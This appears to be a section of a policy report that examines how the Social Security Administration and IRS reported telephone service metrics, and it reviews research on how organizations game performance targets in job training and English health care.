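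In the SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Social Security Administration's Telephone Metrics* (2025), auditors concluded that the agency's published telephone figures were accurate and that service had improved. Commissioner Frank Bisignano had agreed to an independent review after Senator Elizabeth Warren disputed the figures. The auditors recalculated the monthly figures from the telephone system's data, tested the formulas and compared the totals with those on SSA's website.

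### How callbacks lowered the average

Callers to SSA's national number first reach an automated menu, where during business hours they can ask for an employee and join a queue. If the system estimates a wait of more than five minutes, it offers a callback, which lets callers hang up and keep their place. SSA records a wait of zero minutes for anyone who accepts the first offer. For someone who holds for a while and accepts a later offer, it counts only the time spent on hold.

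The original goal page defined the wait as the time from when a call entered the queue until an agent answered it. A reader could reasonably have assumed that this covered people who hung up but kept their place in the queue.

In fiscal 2025 SSA employees handled 33.1 million calls, 9.3 million from people who stayed on hold and 23.8 million through callbacks. The callers who stayed on hold were therefore about 28 percent of the total (9.3 ÷ 33.1). They accounted for all the waiting time SSA counted, except for time other callers spent on hold before being offered a callback. If the average across all calls was 15 minutes, those who stayed on hold must have waited roughly 53 minutes on average (15 ÷ 0.28). Nextgov's *SSA phone wait times longer than publicly reported metrics, per OIG report* put their average at 59 minutes, apparently by averaging the twelve monthly figures without adjusting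 for the number of calls.

The inspector general's monthly figures show both how large the gap was and how much the service improved:

| | October 2024 | January 2025 | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported average speed of answer | 13 minutes | 30 minutes | 7 minutes |
| Average hold, for callers who took no callback | 51 minutes | 100 minutes | 19 minutes |
| Average wait for a callback | 109 minutes | 152 minutes | 62 minutes |
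| Calls abandoned in the queue | 1.6 million | 3.4 million | 0.9 million |

Applying the yearly shares to September's waits gives an illustrative average of about 50 minutes from joining the queue to speaking with an employee, compared with the 7 minutes SSA reported. Twenty-eight percent of 19 minutes is about 5 minutes, and 72 percent of 62 minutes is about 45.

The yearly shares may not fit September well, because shorter queues mean fewer callback offers. The reported average suggests that about 37 percent of callers held that month (7 ÷ 19), which would make the combined wait about 46 minutes, hardly better.

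A similar estimate for the whole year does not need borrowed shares, because SSA's 15-minute figure already averages hold time over everyone who reached an employee. The estimate only has to add the callback waits. These averaged 108.6 minutes for 72 percent of callers, which adds about 78 minutes and brings the total to about 93. This is approximate, since some people both waited on hold and waited for a callback, but no plausible correction would bring it near 15.

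The workload tables in the same performance report list 13.9 percent of calls as meeting a "service level" of under ten minutes. SSA does not define the measure there, but it cannot be counting callbacks as zero-minute waits, because callbacks alone made up a quarter of all calls the national line received. SSA thus seems to have treated the same callers in two ways in one document, and it used the more flattering method for its headline goal.

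The average speed of answer is a fair measure of the time people spent on hold, averaged over everyone who reached an employee. It is not a valid measure of how long people waited for help, but SSA repeatedly presented it as one. Its press release on the audit, *Inspector General Report Confirms Significant Customer Service Improvements at Social Security* (2025), announced that the "average wait time" had fallen from 30 minutes to 7. In a letter to Congress, SSA also reported "an average wait time of 7 minutes" for September. A legislator who read either statement would have had no reason to suspect that most callers had waited about an hour.

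Warren's staff had noticed the difference by making calls themselves. They waited an average of 105 minutes for an agent without a callback, although many of the calls dropped. For June 2025, the inspector general found an average hold of 64.5 minutes, while the reported speed of answer was 13.3 minutes. The staff's average was higher than the audited figure, but closer to it than the official number was.

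### Callers the average never counted

About 25 million calls in fiscal 2025 ended without service, compared with the 33.1 million that employees handled. SSA classes most of them as abandoned in the queue. That category includes people who hung up while on hold, people who missed three attempts to call them back, and callbacks that SSA canceled because employees had not made them by the end of the day. Another 3 million calls got a busy message. SSA's averages exclude the time all these people spent waiting.

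The word "abandoned" is a little unfair to callers who accepted a callback from the agency and never received one. One person may also have made several of the 25 million calls, so the total doesn't mean that 25 million people went without help.

An average that leaves out failed calls can also improve because more callers give up. If someone who would have waited 90 minutes hangs up after 30, that long wait is not counted. This probably did not cause the improvement during fiscal 2025, because abandoned calls fell along with the waits after January, but no one could have known that from the average alone.

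The measure also covers only calls to SSA's national number, although people can call their local field office directly. From October 2025 to April 2026, field offices received 32.1 million calls, compared with 48.3 million to the national number. The average speed of answer was 13.9 minutes at field offices and 8.4 minutes on the national number. The audit did not examine direct calls to field offices either.

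### Automated calls and unsolved problems

SSA says it served 68 million callers in fiscal 2025, and automation handled about half of them. The new telephone system includes a chatbot that can answer 74 common questions. According to the SSA Office of the Inspector General, the number of calls handled by automation rose from about 300,000 a month in fiscal 2024 to almost 2.9 million in fiscal 2025.

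Both figures in that comparison are questionable. Through April 2025, SSA counted each automated response as a call, so a person who asked about a replacement card and then about an office's address counted as two calls. SSA corrected the method from May onward but left the earlier months' counts in the annual total, according to a footnote in its performance report. The auditors described this error and accepted only the May to September figures as accurate, which is hard to reconcile with their general conclusion.

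The starting figure is uncertain too, because the auditors did not check SSA's data for fiscal 2024. SSA's later tables list 6.7 million self-service callers for the first seven months of that year, or nearly a million a month, and 24.7 million for the same months of fiscal 2025, an increase of less than fourfold. Automation clearly grew a great deal, but the "tenfold" figure is unreliable.

A larger gap is whether these callers got what they needed. SSA offers a survey after the call to people who speak to an employee. In fiscal 2025, an average of 87 percent of respondents said the agency had resolved their issue on the first contact. People who receive only automated service don't get this survey. They can comment through SSA's website, but that form covers every kind of service, and a person who needed the telephone may be unlikely to use it. SSA also reviews transcripts of automated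 calls to find problems.

SSA could therefore count two callers as served even if one got a correct answer from the chatbot and the other got a useless answer, hung up and drove to a field office. If the second person calls again, SSA may count that person twice. The number of callers served is an output, and SSA would need a follow-up survey or a program evaluation to find out what resulted from the calls.

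SSA had other measures of how customers felt. For fiscal 2025 it aimed to raise satisfaction with three of its main services, and it missed all three targets:

| Service | Satisfaction target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Retirement applications | 93.1% | 89.7% |
| Disability applications | 76.3% | 72.7% |
| Online replacement cards | 91.3% | 89.1% |

The agency then discontinued the measure. It also dropped its target for the accuracy of initial disability decisions, which it had met. It kept its measures of speed of answer and disability claim processing time, and set much harder targets for both. To SSA's credit, an appendix to the performance report lists the discontinued measures and their final results. But with the remaining measures, Congress is less likely to notice if SSA speeds up service by lowering its quality.

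SSA also cut back the telephone figures on its public website. In March 2025 it had posted 13 additional measures, including the average hold time and the average wait for a callback. By July the site's only remaining telephone measures were the speed of answer, the number and share of calls handled by automation, the total served, and the percentage of calls answered within various intervals.

In The Washington Post's *Social Security stops reporting call wait times and other metrics* (2025), a spokesperson said SSA was updating its measures to better reflect customers' real experiences and point them to the fastest service. According to Nextgov, Bisignano told lawmakers that the agency had changed the figures to avoid discouraging people from calling. That concern has some merit, since a person who sees a two-hour wait may put off an important call. But it does not explain why SSA needed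 to withhold monthly averages for past periods, which are useful mainly to people who want to judge the agency.

Five commissioners or acting commissioners led the Social Security Administration during the fiscal year, and staff told the auditors that the website changes reflected each leadership's view of what mattered most to the public. The agency kept tracking callback waits after it stopped publishing them. It did not track the median wait, which a few very long waits would distort less than they would the average. It also did not record the estimated waits it gave people who accepted callbacks, so nobody could check whether it called them back within the estimated time.

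### The agency's case and the newer figures

Service did improve between January and September 2025. The average hold time fell by four-fifths, the average callback wait by more than half, and abandoned calls by almost three-quarters. These comparisons don't depend on how SSA counts callbacks. The agency also had an unusual burden early in the year, when a new law changed the benefits of more than 3.2 million people and many of them called.

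Part of the improvement came from moving staff. By June, the number of employees available for the national line had fallen 13 percent, to just over 4,000. In July SSA began assigning about 1,000 field office employees to the line each day, and the average speed of answer dropped from 13.3 minutes to 7.5. On the days they were assigned to the line, these employees did none of their usual work, including serving visitors. Managers told the auditors that they had seen no major problems in the field offices so far, but the auditors did not test this.

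There is also a reasonable argument for SSA's treatment of callbacks. A person waiting for a callback can cook or go back to work, while a person on hold has to keep listening. An hour waiting for a callback is therefore not as bad as an hour on hold, and an average that counted both equally would make a useful service look like a failure.

But SSA counts callback waits as zero, which is hard to defend. People have to keep the phone near them and be free to talk when it rings, and they lose their place if they miss all three attempts. Even if a minute spent waiting for a callback counted as only a tenth of a minute on hold, the fiscal 2025 average would rise from 15 minutes to about 23, above the 18-minute target. SSA did not necessarily miss its goal, since it set the target for a measure that excluded those waits, but the favorable result depends heavily on a choice the agency did not explain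 in its report.

The comparison with earlier years is less certain for the same reason. The reported average fell from 27.6 minutes in fiscal 2024 to 15 in fiscal 2025. But the original goal listed callbacks among the features SSA still had to put in place, so some of the drop may have come from more people accepting callbacks, which count as zero in the average. The audit doesn't give hold or callback waits for fiscal 2024 that could show how much of the drop this explains.

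SSA set targets of 6 minutes for fiscal 2026 and 3 minutes for fiscal 2027. It reported an average of 5.6 minutes for fiscal 2026, within its target, in *Social Security Administration Reports Best Performance in Agency History for FY 2026* (October 2026). It also said that no callers had received a busy message in the last six months and that automation had handled 40 percent of calls. An agency statement in the Cibola Citizen put the July 2026 average at 0.6 minutes.

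The July figure is probably good news even after allowing for callbacks. If 28 percent of callers had stayed on hold, as in fiscal 2025, an overall average of 0.6 minutes would mean that those callers waited about two minutes on average. SSA offers callbacks only when it expects a wait of more than five minutes, so most callers would not have been offered one, and callbacks should no longer have distorted the figure much.

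The full year is harder to judge because the figures SSA published for its first seven months, which averaged 8.4 minutes, leave out callback waits. The agency's other target, the share of calls that meet the ten-minute service level, may be more informative because a call apparently does not meet it if the caller waits an hour for a callback. SSA plans to raise that share from 13.9 percent in fiscal 2025 to 33 percent in fiscal 2026 and 75 percent in fiscal 2027.

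## How targets are gamed and what studies have found

The Social Security Administration's telephone average misled readers because of how the agency counted callbacks. Targets can also change what an agency does. Managers who know that Congress, the White House or the press will judge them by a number have a reason to improve it, and the easiest way to do so may not help the public.

### Gaming, falsification and honest priorities

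Gaming a target means using true data to improve the reported figure without serving the target's purpose, or while harming it. Falsification means recording untrue data. Suppose a clinic promises to see every patient within 30 minutes. A receptionist who writes down 29 minutes for someone who waited 45 is falsifying the record. The clinic is gaming the target if it sends a nurse to greet each patient after 25 minutes, then makes the patient wait another two hours for a doctor. An auditor who compares the records with what happened will find the receptionist's false entry but miss the gaming, because the nurse's entries are accurate.

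Setting priorities is different from both. An agency without enough staff has to leave some work undone, and it can honestly put telephone calls ahead of letters if its leaders think calls matter more and say that letters will wait. A useful test is whether managers would make the same choice if nobody published the figure. The answer is often unclear, because people can game a target without meaning harm, and a manager may sincerely believe that meeting the target is the job.

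Researchers often use "gaming" more loosely than this report does. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006), a study of targets in England's National Health Service (NHS), defines it as "reactive subversion", such as hitting a target while missing its point, or letting performance fall where no target applies. Its examples also include altered records, which this report counts as falsification.

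### The main forms

The invented job-training program, whose target is to have 70 percent of former trainees in work six months after they finish, could be gamed in all the common ways.

| Form | What managers do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shifting effort | Move staff from unmeasured work to measured work | Fill any vacancy quickly and stop advising trainees on pay |
| Bunching at the threshold | Do just enough to reach the line | Help trainees keep their jobs for six months, then stop |
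| Holding back results | Avoid beating the target by much, so that next year's stays low | Ease off once the rate reaches 72 percent |
| Selecting easy cases | Serve people who would probably succeed anyway | Favor applicants with recent work experience |
| Shifting the timing | Move results into or out of the period that counts | Delay a trainee's official finishing date until a job turns up |
| Changing what counts | Redraw a category | Treat people who drop out early as never enrolled |

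Bunching occurs because managers get no credit for improving a case that already meets a fixed target or cannot meet it. A four-hour limit in an emergency department gives staff a strong reason to hurry a patient who has waited three hours and fifty minutes, but little reason to hurry one who has waited five hours.

Managers hold back results when they expect this year's performance to determine next year's target. Economists call this the ratchet effect. According to Bevan and Hood, it was endemic in Soviet industry, where a prudent factory director would exceed the plan by 5 percent but never by 25. It is hard to prevent both the ratchet effect and bunching. When all hospitals share a single target, a good year doesn't raise a hospital's next target, but they all have an incentive to perform close to the target. Basing each hospital's target on its own record reduces this bunching but gives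 hospitals a reason to hold back.

American agencies have some reason to worry that beating a target will lead to a harder one (the ratchet effect), because last year's result is an obvious guide to what they can reach. The Social Security Administration, for example, set itself a much harder telephone target after it beat the old one.

Selecting easy cases, often called cream skimming, can make a program look better while it does less good. Suppose a training program has one place left. Training would raise applicant A's chance of finding work from 80 percent to 85 percent, and applicant B's from 30 percent to 55 percent. B would gain five times as much, but a manager judged by the share of trainees in work will choose A. *The Impact of Performance Incentives on Providing Job Training to the Poor* (1993) raised this objection to the federal training program of the time. The program's stated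 goals were changes in employment and earnings, but its standards measured only the levels after training.

### Why a good measure of one task can hurt another

Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom gave the classic account of how rewards shift effort between tasks in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). They considered a worker with several tasks, only some of which an employer can measure well. Strongly rewarding the measurable tasks draws effort away from the others, even if the measure is perfectly accurate.

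Suppose an office has 100 staff hours to divide between telephones and letters. If it spends p hours on phones and l hours on letters, the total value of its work is 10√p + 10√l, so each additional hour on either task adds less than the one before.

If the office splits its time evenly, each task produces 10√50, or about 71, for a total of 141. An even split gives the highest total because an extra hour is then worth the same on either task. Now suppose its superiors publish only the phone score. The office puts all 100 hours into phones, and its phone score rises from 71 to 100, a gain of 41 percent. Letters produce nothing, so total value falls from 141 to 100, a loss of 29 percent that does not appear in the annual report.

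The damage depends heavily on how high the target is. To reach a phone score of 85, the office needs about 72 hours, and the remaining 28 produce a letter score of 53. The total is 138, less than 3 percent below the best possible. A target of 95 takes about 90 hours and cuts the total to 126, which is 11 percent below the best possible. The last few points on the measured task reduce the total most because each additional hour taken from letters lowers the letter score by more than the hour before.

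Holmström and Milgrom concluded from their model that an employer may do better with weak incentives, or a flat salary, than with a strong reward for the part of a job that is easy to measure. Bevan and Hood read the model as showing that neither a few good measures nor a larger set of poor ones will avoid serious distortion.

The example assumes, however, that the office has exactly 100 hours of useful work available. If a target leads staff to free up 20 more hours by cutting wasted time, they could spend 70 hours on phones and still spend 50 on letters, and total value would rise to 154. Only evidence can settle whether a target shifts effort or adds to it, and the evidence differs from case to case.

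### The tax agency's telephone score

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) had almost the same choice as the office in the example. Its customer service representatives both answer telephones and process letters, but for more than 20 years its best-known service indicator covered only the telephones. This "level of service" was the number of calls employees answered on the agency's main lines, divided by the number its system routed to them. In the *Filing Season 2024 Report Card* (2024), the Treasury Department announced a level of 88 percent for the tax filing season, which runs from January to mid-April, compared with the Treasury secretary's goal of 85 percent.

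Many people took this to mean that the IRS had answered 88 percent of its calls. In the Taxpayer Advocate Service's *National Taxpayer Advocate's Introductory Remarks* (2024), Erin Collins, who heads that independent office inside the IRS, gave Congress the fuller figures:

| 2024 filing season | Calls received | Answered by an employee | Level of service | Average hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main lines (Accounts Management) | 28 million | 9.0 million (32%) | 88% | 3 minutes |
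| Other lines | 12 million | 3.4 million (29%) | 36% | 21 minutes |
| All lines | 40 million | 12.4 million (31%) | 63% | 8 minutes |

The 88 percent figure came from dividing 9.0 million answered calls by the 10.3 million that the system had sent to employees on the main lines. It left out calls to other lines, calls that ended before the caller joined a queue, and calls that the system sent to a recording. Callers generally could not insist on speaking to a person, so the IRS could raise the figure by routing more of them to automated answers.

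The 31 percent figure also has a weakness, because a recording may have been enough for many callers to the refund hotline. That line alone received 8.3 million calls, and employees answered about 1 percent of them, probably because they could see little more about a refund than the caller could find online. But the IRS also answered only 16 percent of 3 million calls to a line for people whose refunds it had frozen on suspicion of identity theft, and those callers had to prove who they were before they could get their money.

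The IRS's choice of phone lines also affected the trend. Through fiscal 2016, the main group included the line for people who owed taxes and wanted to pay in installments, which received 10.4 million calls that year. In fiscal 2017, the IRS moved that line to another group. The level of service on the main lines rose from 53 percent to 77 percent, according to the Taxpayer Advocate Service, while service on the moved line got slightly worse.

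To answer nearly every call at busy times, the IRS had to keep many employees on the phones at quiet times too, and it could not easily switch them to answering letters for an hour. They spent 1.27 million hours waiting for calls during the 2023 filing season, or 34 percent of their time on the main lines, and 1.1 million hours in 2024. The Taxpayer Advocate Service's *National Taxpayer Advocate delivers Annual Report to Congress* (2026) calculated that representatives could have closed more than 1.5 million paper cases in the 2023 idle time, based on an average of 1.21 cases an hour.

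That is an upper limit, because no call center can operate without idle time. But replies to letters did suffer. At the end of the 2024 season, the main group had 6.8 million letters and cases on hand, and 66 percent of them were late by the agency's own standards, up from 61 percent a year earlier. Some of the people waiting for replies called to ask what had happened, so the IRS's effort to answer the phone led to more calls. This effect is missing from the simple model, in which neglected letters only lose value.

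The filing season target also covered only part of the year. In fiscal 2023 the main lines reached 85 percent during the season and 40 percent in the other eight and a half months. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), the agency's outside auditor, found a similar drop the next year. Its *Telephone Level of Service and Average Wait Times* (2025) gives monthly figures for those lines ranging from 92 percent in January 2024 to 48 percent in June. TIGTA also noted that the IRS restarted its measurement of wait time whenever an employee transferred a caller to another queue. Employees transferred about a third of calls at least once without resolving them.

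Some of this was honest priority-setting. The secretary announced the goal publicly, most people deal with the IRS only during the filing season, and callers on the main lines got through much faster than during the pandemic. The IRS explained its grouping of lines in a statement printed by CPA Practice Advisor (2025), saying that the main lines and the others drew on different appropriations and that it reported the measure as budget rules required. TIGTA confirmed that OMB and the Treasury choose the measure, which appears in the performance plan and report, but the IRS could have published broader figures beside it.

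Managers probably would not have had employees wait by the phones for over a million hours, while millions of letters were late, if the level of service had not been the published goal. That part of the case fits the definition of gaming. It did not require anyone to act in bad faith, and the employees were doing what their managers asked.

TIGTA recommended that the IRS publicize year-round figures for all its staffed lines. The IRS refused, saying that the level of service does not show what callers experience and that waiting times for other lines would confuse people. The first reason is also a fairly good argument against using the level of service as a headline goal. Accounting Today's *IRS inaccurately reported short wait times* quoted Kenneth Corbin, the head of taxpayer services, as saying that the agency was always dividing resources between calls and other critical work, and that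 it consistently met or exceeded the secretary's goals.

### What happened when the IRS lowered its goal

The IRS lost 27 percent of its workforce during 2025, including 22 percent of its customer service representatives. According to Johnson and Holtzblatt in *Will New IRS Performance Metrics Measure Up?*, the agency had planned to hire 3,500 representatives to reach 85 percent again in 2026. It hired about two-thirds of that number and cut the goal to 70 percent. Collins and others had recommended a lower goal for a different reason, to free employees for paperwork.

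According to the Taxpayer Advocate Service's *National Taxpayer Advocate issues mid-year report to Congress* (2026), the main lines reached a 73 percent level of service, while employees answered 21 percent of all calls, down from 25 percent the year before. The average hold over all lines rose from 8 minutes to 14. But the lower goal helped many taxpayers whose letters and account problems might otherwise have gone unresolved for a long time. This is roughly what the model predicts when an office backs away from an extreme target. GAO had found that the backlog of letters was still above its pre-pandemic level at the end of fiscal 2025 and that the IRS had no plan to reduce it.

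Callers outside the main group fared less well under the lower goal. On the installment line, employees answered 31 percent of calls after an average wait of 45 minutes, compared with 42 percent and 23 minutes in 2024. Because the agency also lost staff, it is impossible to say how much the change of goal affected any of these figures.

In January 2026 the IRS also announced that it would stop using its level of service measure. Its chief executive, Frank Bisignano, who also runs the Social Security Administration, said new agency-wide measures would include the average speed of answer, the share of callers who hang up and the time spent on the line. Johnson and Holtzblatt pointed out that he had not defined them. It was unclear, for example, how the IRS would count someone who heard a recording before reaching a person.

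The IRS's new telephone measure differs less from the old one than the announcement suggested. In replies collected in the Taxpayer Advocate Service's *The IRS Does Not Accurately Measure the Quality of Telephone Service*, the IRS described the "Assistor Service Rate", in use since January 26, as the old level of service measure plus live online chats. Bisignano told a congressional committee that people who reached an employee waited nine minutes on average, News From The States reported in *Less people and better results*. Nina Olson, a former National Taxpayer Advocate, objected that the new figures also leave out some calls.

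The IRS planned to introduce a broader measure, the "Customer Response Rate," on October 1, 2026. It counts letters and cases as well as calls and chats, and divides the number handled by the number received. This would remove the reward for neglecting letters altogether. But the measure appears to count a two-minute call the same as an identity theft case, and those cases were taking about 20 months. An agency under pressure could raise its rate by doing more quick work and postponing slow work.

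None of these rates measures whether the IRS solved the caller's problem, so a call handled poorly still counts as answered. TIGTA auditors listened to 200 recorded calls from two lines over three months of 2025 and judged that about a quarter of the callers had not received quality service, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *About a quarter of callers to two IRS lines got poor service*.

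### Job training and the date of a result

Researchers have studied the timing of results most closely in the program created by the Job Training Partnership Act of 1982. The federal government paid local agencies to train disadvantaged people, and agencies that met standards, such as a certain rate of employment, could win extra money. Agencies counted a trainee in their figures on the day they formally ended his or her enrollment, and they had some freedom to choose that day.

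An agency could therefore immediately close the file of a trainee who found work, but keep an unemployed trainee's file open for weeks after the training ended, in case the trainee found a job. At the end of the program year, an agency safely above its standard could close the files of all its unemployed trainees at once, because it would still receive the award despite a few more failures, and those failures would not count against it the next year. An agency just short of the standard could carry its unemployed trainees over into the next year.

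Agencies can mislead readers with true records by choosing when to report them. If they did nothing more, trainees would not be much affected. In *An Empirical Investigation of Gaming Responses to Explicit Performance Incentives*, Courty and Marschke (2004) examined whether the practice also took time and attention away from useful work. They found that agencies timed their reports to maximize their awards, and that this had a negative effect on the program's true goal.

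The study's data are from the late 1980s, before the Act existed, and the awards gave agencies a direct financial reason to pay attention to timing. Most federal departments get no bonus for meeting a performance goal. The study is therefore better evidence of how people act when money depends on a performance measure than of how a typical department acts when it publishes one.

In *Performance Management of U.S. Job Training Programs*, Barnow and Smith (2004) reviewed the evidence and similarly found that performance systems mostly encouraged cream skimming and strategic behavior and did little to increase the average benefit to participants. Rising employment rates under such a system would therefore have given legislators little reason to think that training had become more effective.

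### Targets and fear in English health care

The English targets carried even higher stakes. From 2001 the government published annual ratings of zero to three stars for NHS organizations, based on a few key targets and a larger set of indicators. Managers of organizations with no stars risked losing their jobs. Bevan and Hood called the regime "targets and terror". Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland had broadly similar health services but did not publish such ratings, so researchers could compare them with England.

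The reported improvements were large. The share of patients who spent more than four hours in an emergency department fell from 23 percent in 2002 to 5.3 percent between April and June 2004. By March 2003 almost nobody in England was officially waiting more than a year for planned hospital admission, compared with 10 percent of waiting patients in Scotland, 16 percent in Wales and 22 percent in Northern Ireland.

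In *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls*, Bevan and Hamblin (2009) examined ambulance services in the four UK countries, which all had a target of reaching 75 percent of potentially life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. Only England met the target, and only England publicly shamed services that missed it. Bevan and Hamblin argued that England succeeded because its services feared damage to their reputations.

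An experiment in Wisconsin, which Bevan and Hamblin describe, supports them. Judith Hibbard and colleagues compared hospitals whose safety scores they published widely, hospitals that received their scores privately, and hospitals that received none. The first group made significantly greater efforts to improve. Its managers were worried about their hospitals' reputations. They did not expect to lose patients, and market shares hardly changed. This suggests that publishing a performance report can affect an agency even when no money depends on it, provided that people notice the report.

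Bevan and Hood then looked for what lay behind the English figures, and found plenty of gaming:

- Some hospitals made patients wait in ambulances outside the emergency department until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours. Those ambulances could not answer other calls.
- Doctors reported in surveys that hospitals had brought in extra staff and canceled operations during the period in which the government measured emergency waits.
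- Under a separate rule, emergency patients had to be in a hospital bed within 12 hours. Some hospitals put trolleys in hallways and called them beds.
- There were strong allegations that some ambulance services had moved depots from the countryside to towns, where they could reach more people within eight minutes.

In the worst example, a hospital's eye clinic met its waiting-time target for new patients by canceling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. The clinic may really have seen every new patient on time, but 25 existing patients lost their sight over two years because of the cancellations and delays. Bevan and Hood thought this number was probably an underestimate.

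Falsification was a separate problem. Inspectors who plotted ambulance response times expected the number of responses to fall fairly smoothly with each extra minute. At some services, they instead found a spike at eight minutes and too few responses just after it. Staff had apparently "corrected" times between eight and nine minutes, and the inspectors found evidence of this at a third of services. Auditors who spot-checked 41 hospital organizations found that three had deliberately misreported their waiting lists.

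A survey raised further doubts about the emergency figures. In 2004–05 hospitals officially dealt with 96 percent of emergency patients within four hours, but only 77 percent of patients surveyed said they were there for less than four hours. The gap of 19 percentage points is too large to dismiss, although people remember waits badly and may start counting earlier than the hospital does.

Publishing surgeons' results tempted them to select easy cases. New York State began to publish death rates after heart bypass operations in 1989, adjusted for how ill the patients were, and by 1992 it had the lowest adjusted rate in the country. Bevan and Hamblin contrast this with a finding that mandatory reporting gives surgeons and hospitals an incentive to turn away difficult patients, though both can be true. Bevan and Hood explain that individual surgeons face such great pressure because only about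 2 percent of patients die, so one more death has a dramatic effect on a year's figures.

### Studies that found real gains

A target can succeed overall even if it is gamed in some places. In *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care* (2010), Carol Propper and colleagues compared waiting times in England and Scotland before and after England introduced its strict target regime, and followed English hospitals over time. They found that the targets cut waits without evident harm to patients' health at discharge and without diverting effort from less closely monitored care. The comparison with Scotland helps rule out causes that affected both countries, though English hospitals were also receiving much more money at the time.

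In *Performance Improvement and Performance Dysfunction*, Kelman and Friedman used data from all 155 English hospital organizations to study the four-hour emergency target. Waiting times improved dramatically between 2003 and 2006, and the researchers found no evidence of the harmful side effects critics had predicted.

This does not necessarily contradict Bevan and Hood, because the two studies addressed different questions. Bevan and Hood collected instances of gaming that inspectors, auditors or doctors had found. Kelman and Friedman looked for effects large and common enough to appear across a whole country's hospitals. A tactic used at a dozen hospitals could do serious harm there without showing up in the national data. A study of emergency departments also would not detect gaming in an eye clinic.

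*Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (2018), by Jonathan Gruber, Thomas Hoe and George Stoye, provided stronger evidence because it examined deaths, which hospitals cannot easily misreport. The researchers estimated how long emergency patients would have waited without the four-hour limit and compared this with the actual distribution of waits, which peaks sharply just before four hours. The limit shortened affected patients' waits by about 20 minutes. It also distorted medical decisions, leading doctors to order more treatment in the emergency department and admit more patients to the hospital. Mortality among the affected patients fell by about 14 percent, which the researchers concluded was probably due more to the shorter waits than to the extra admissions.

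This result shows that a peak at a threshold is not always proof of harm. The peak shows that doctors responded to the limit. If they responded by seeing sick people sooner, hospitals improved the figure by doing what the target was meant to achieve. That is not gaming under the definition used here, even if some of the extra admissions were unnecessary.

### When targets help and when they harm

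A target is safest when the easiest way to improve the number is also the way to do the job. The four-hour limit on emergency department waits worked partly because long waits are dangerous, so staff who reduced them were already serving the target's purpose. In contrast, an IRS employee who answers the phone may not solve the caller's problem, and a training agency achieves almost nothing by enrolling someone who was about to find work.

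A second condition is spare capacity, because an organization that already uses its time well can respond to pressure only by doing less of something else. English hospitals had growing budgets, and evidence from Propper and colleagues suggests they could shorten waits without taking much from other patients. IRS representatives could not answer a call and a letter at the same time, so a higher phone score meant fewer letters answered.

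Staff also need a practical way to game the target. Local training agencies chose the date on which a result counted, and ambulance crews recorded their own response times. A measure of whether patients are alive a month later is much harder for an emergency department to manipulate. The Office of Health Economics (OHE), summarizing research by Elkomy and Cookson, noted that a hospital can meet a waiting-time target by moving to day surgery or by discharging patients too early to free their beds. The waiting-time figure would be the same in both cases, and which method managers choose depends a good deal on whether anyone monitors what happens to patients after discharge.

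High stakes strengthen both good and bad responses to targets. The threat to reputations that got English ambulances to patients sooner also gave crews a reason to alter their recorded times. Bevan and Hood worried that honest managers would gradually change as they saw colleagues praised for doctored or hollow results and learned that candor would count against them. They described hospital managers who had disclosed their own failures. St George's in London, for example, suspended its heart and lung transplants after two runs of bad results, before the government withdrew its status as a transplant center. Punishing every bad number will tend to discourage that sort of conduct.

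This implies that the risk of gaming under the Act varies from goal to goal. Many of the targets agencies publish attract little attention, so managers have little reason to distort their work to meet them. The risk is greater for the few targets that a secretary announces or a newspaper follows, especially when those targets cover only part of the employees' job.

### Why nobody knows how common gaming is

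Bevan and Hood estimated that a "significant minority" of English health organizations gamed their targets, from 7 to 33 percent in the studies they cited. The low end matches the three of 41 hospital organizations that misreported waiting lists, and the high end matches the third of ambulance services that altered response times. Because both figures count organizations that altered records, they give little indication of how many met targets with accurate data but without the improvements the targets were meant to produce.

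Even for falsification, the number of cases found depends on which organizations auditors visit and how well they detect it, as well as on how common it is. Suppose auditors had a 50 percent chance of recognizing deliberate misreporting at an organization that practiced it. Three cases out of 41 would then suggest about six offenders, or 15 percent. If their chance was only 20 percent, the estimate would be 15 offenders, or 37 percent. If they had picked organizations they already suspected, the rate among all organizations could be lower than the 7 percent detected.

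Nobody in England looked systematically for gaming of hospital targets. Bevan and Hood found that central units made some statistical checks, but that most evidence of gaming turned up by chance, in anecdotes or in inquiries into something else. They suggested that the government might have preferred not to know, since ministers, like the hospitals, had an interest in good results. Soviet supervisors, who also depended on their factories' figures, had knowingly allowed gaming and sometimes encouraged it. An American department that reports on its bureaus has a similar interest in good results, as does an administration that clears the department's report.

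Gaming is also harder to detect than falsification because there is no false entry to find. Bevan and Hood distinguish four situations that are equally consistent with an organization's report that it has met a target. All may be well, or the organization may have met the target by neglecting work that nobody measures, met it in a way that defeats its purpose, or missed it and hidden the fact.

Researchers can look for gaming in the overall figures without trying to catch anyone. In *A General Test of Gaming*, Courty and Marschke proposed comparing an indicator with an organization's true goal before and after the indicator starts to count. Suppose the training centers with high employment rates used to be the ones that helped their trainees most. If that connection weakens once the government rewards high employment rates, some centers have probably found ways to raise their rates other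 than helping trainees more. Courty and Marschke found the weakening they expected in data from a public organization.

The test can show that gaming has occurred and roughly how much it has damaged an indicator, but not who did it. It needs a separate measure of the true goal, taken before and after the target began. Few agencies have one, because they would probably have made it the target if they did.

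## What Congress does with the reports

Agencies can game their targets without recording anything false, so someone outside the agency has to read its figures critically. The Act gives that job mainly to Congress. But committees have seldom used the reports to decide what to fund or change, and in 2024 Congress repealed the only steps it had prescribed for agencies that kept missing their goals.

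### When an agency misses a goal

Congress barred outsiders from suing to enforce the 1993 Act, so a job seeker who thinks a training program's figures are misleading cannot ask a judge to correct them. The U.S. Code note recording this bar refers to the 1993 provisions, most of which Congress replaced in 2010, so a lawyer might argue that the bar does not cover the newer ones. The job seeker would still have to persuade a court that a flawed performance report had caused a concrete injury, which would be difficult.

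From 2011 to 2024, the law did prescribe a response to failure. In the 2010 amendments, Congress told OMB to determine each fiscal year whether agencies had met their goals. OMB had to report the unmet goals to the agency head, the main oversight committee in each chamber, and GAO. Further duties depended on how long the failure lasted:

| Years missed in a row | Who had to act | What they had to do |
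|---|---|---|
| One | Agency head | Give OMB an improvement plan with measurable milestones, and put a senior official in charge of the work on each unmet goal |
| Two | Agency head | Tell Congress how the administration would improve performance, including any changes in law or extra funding |
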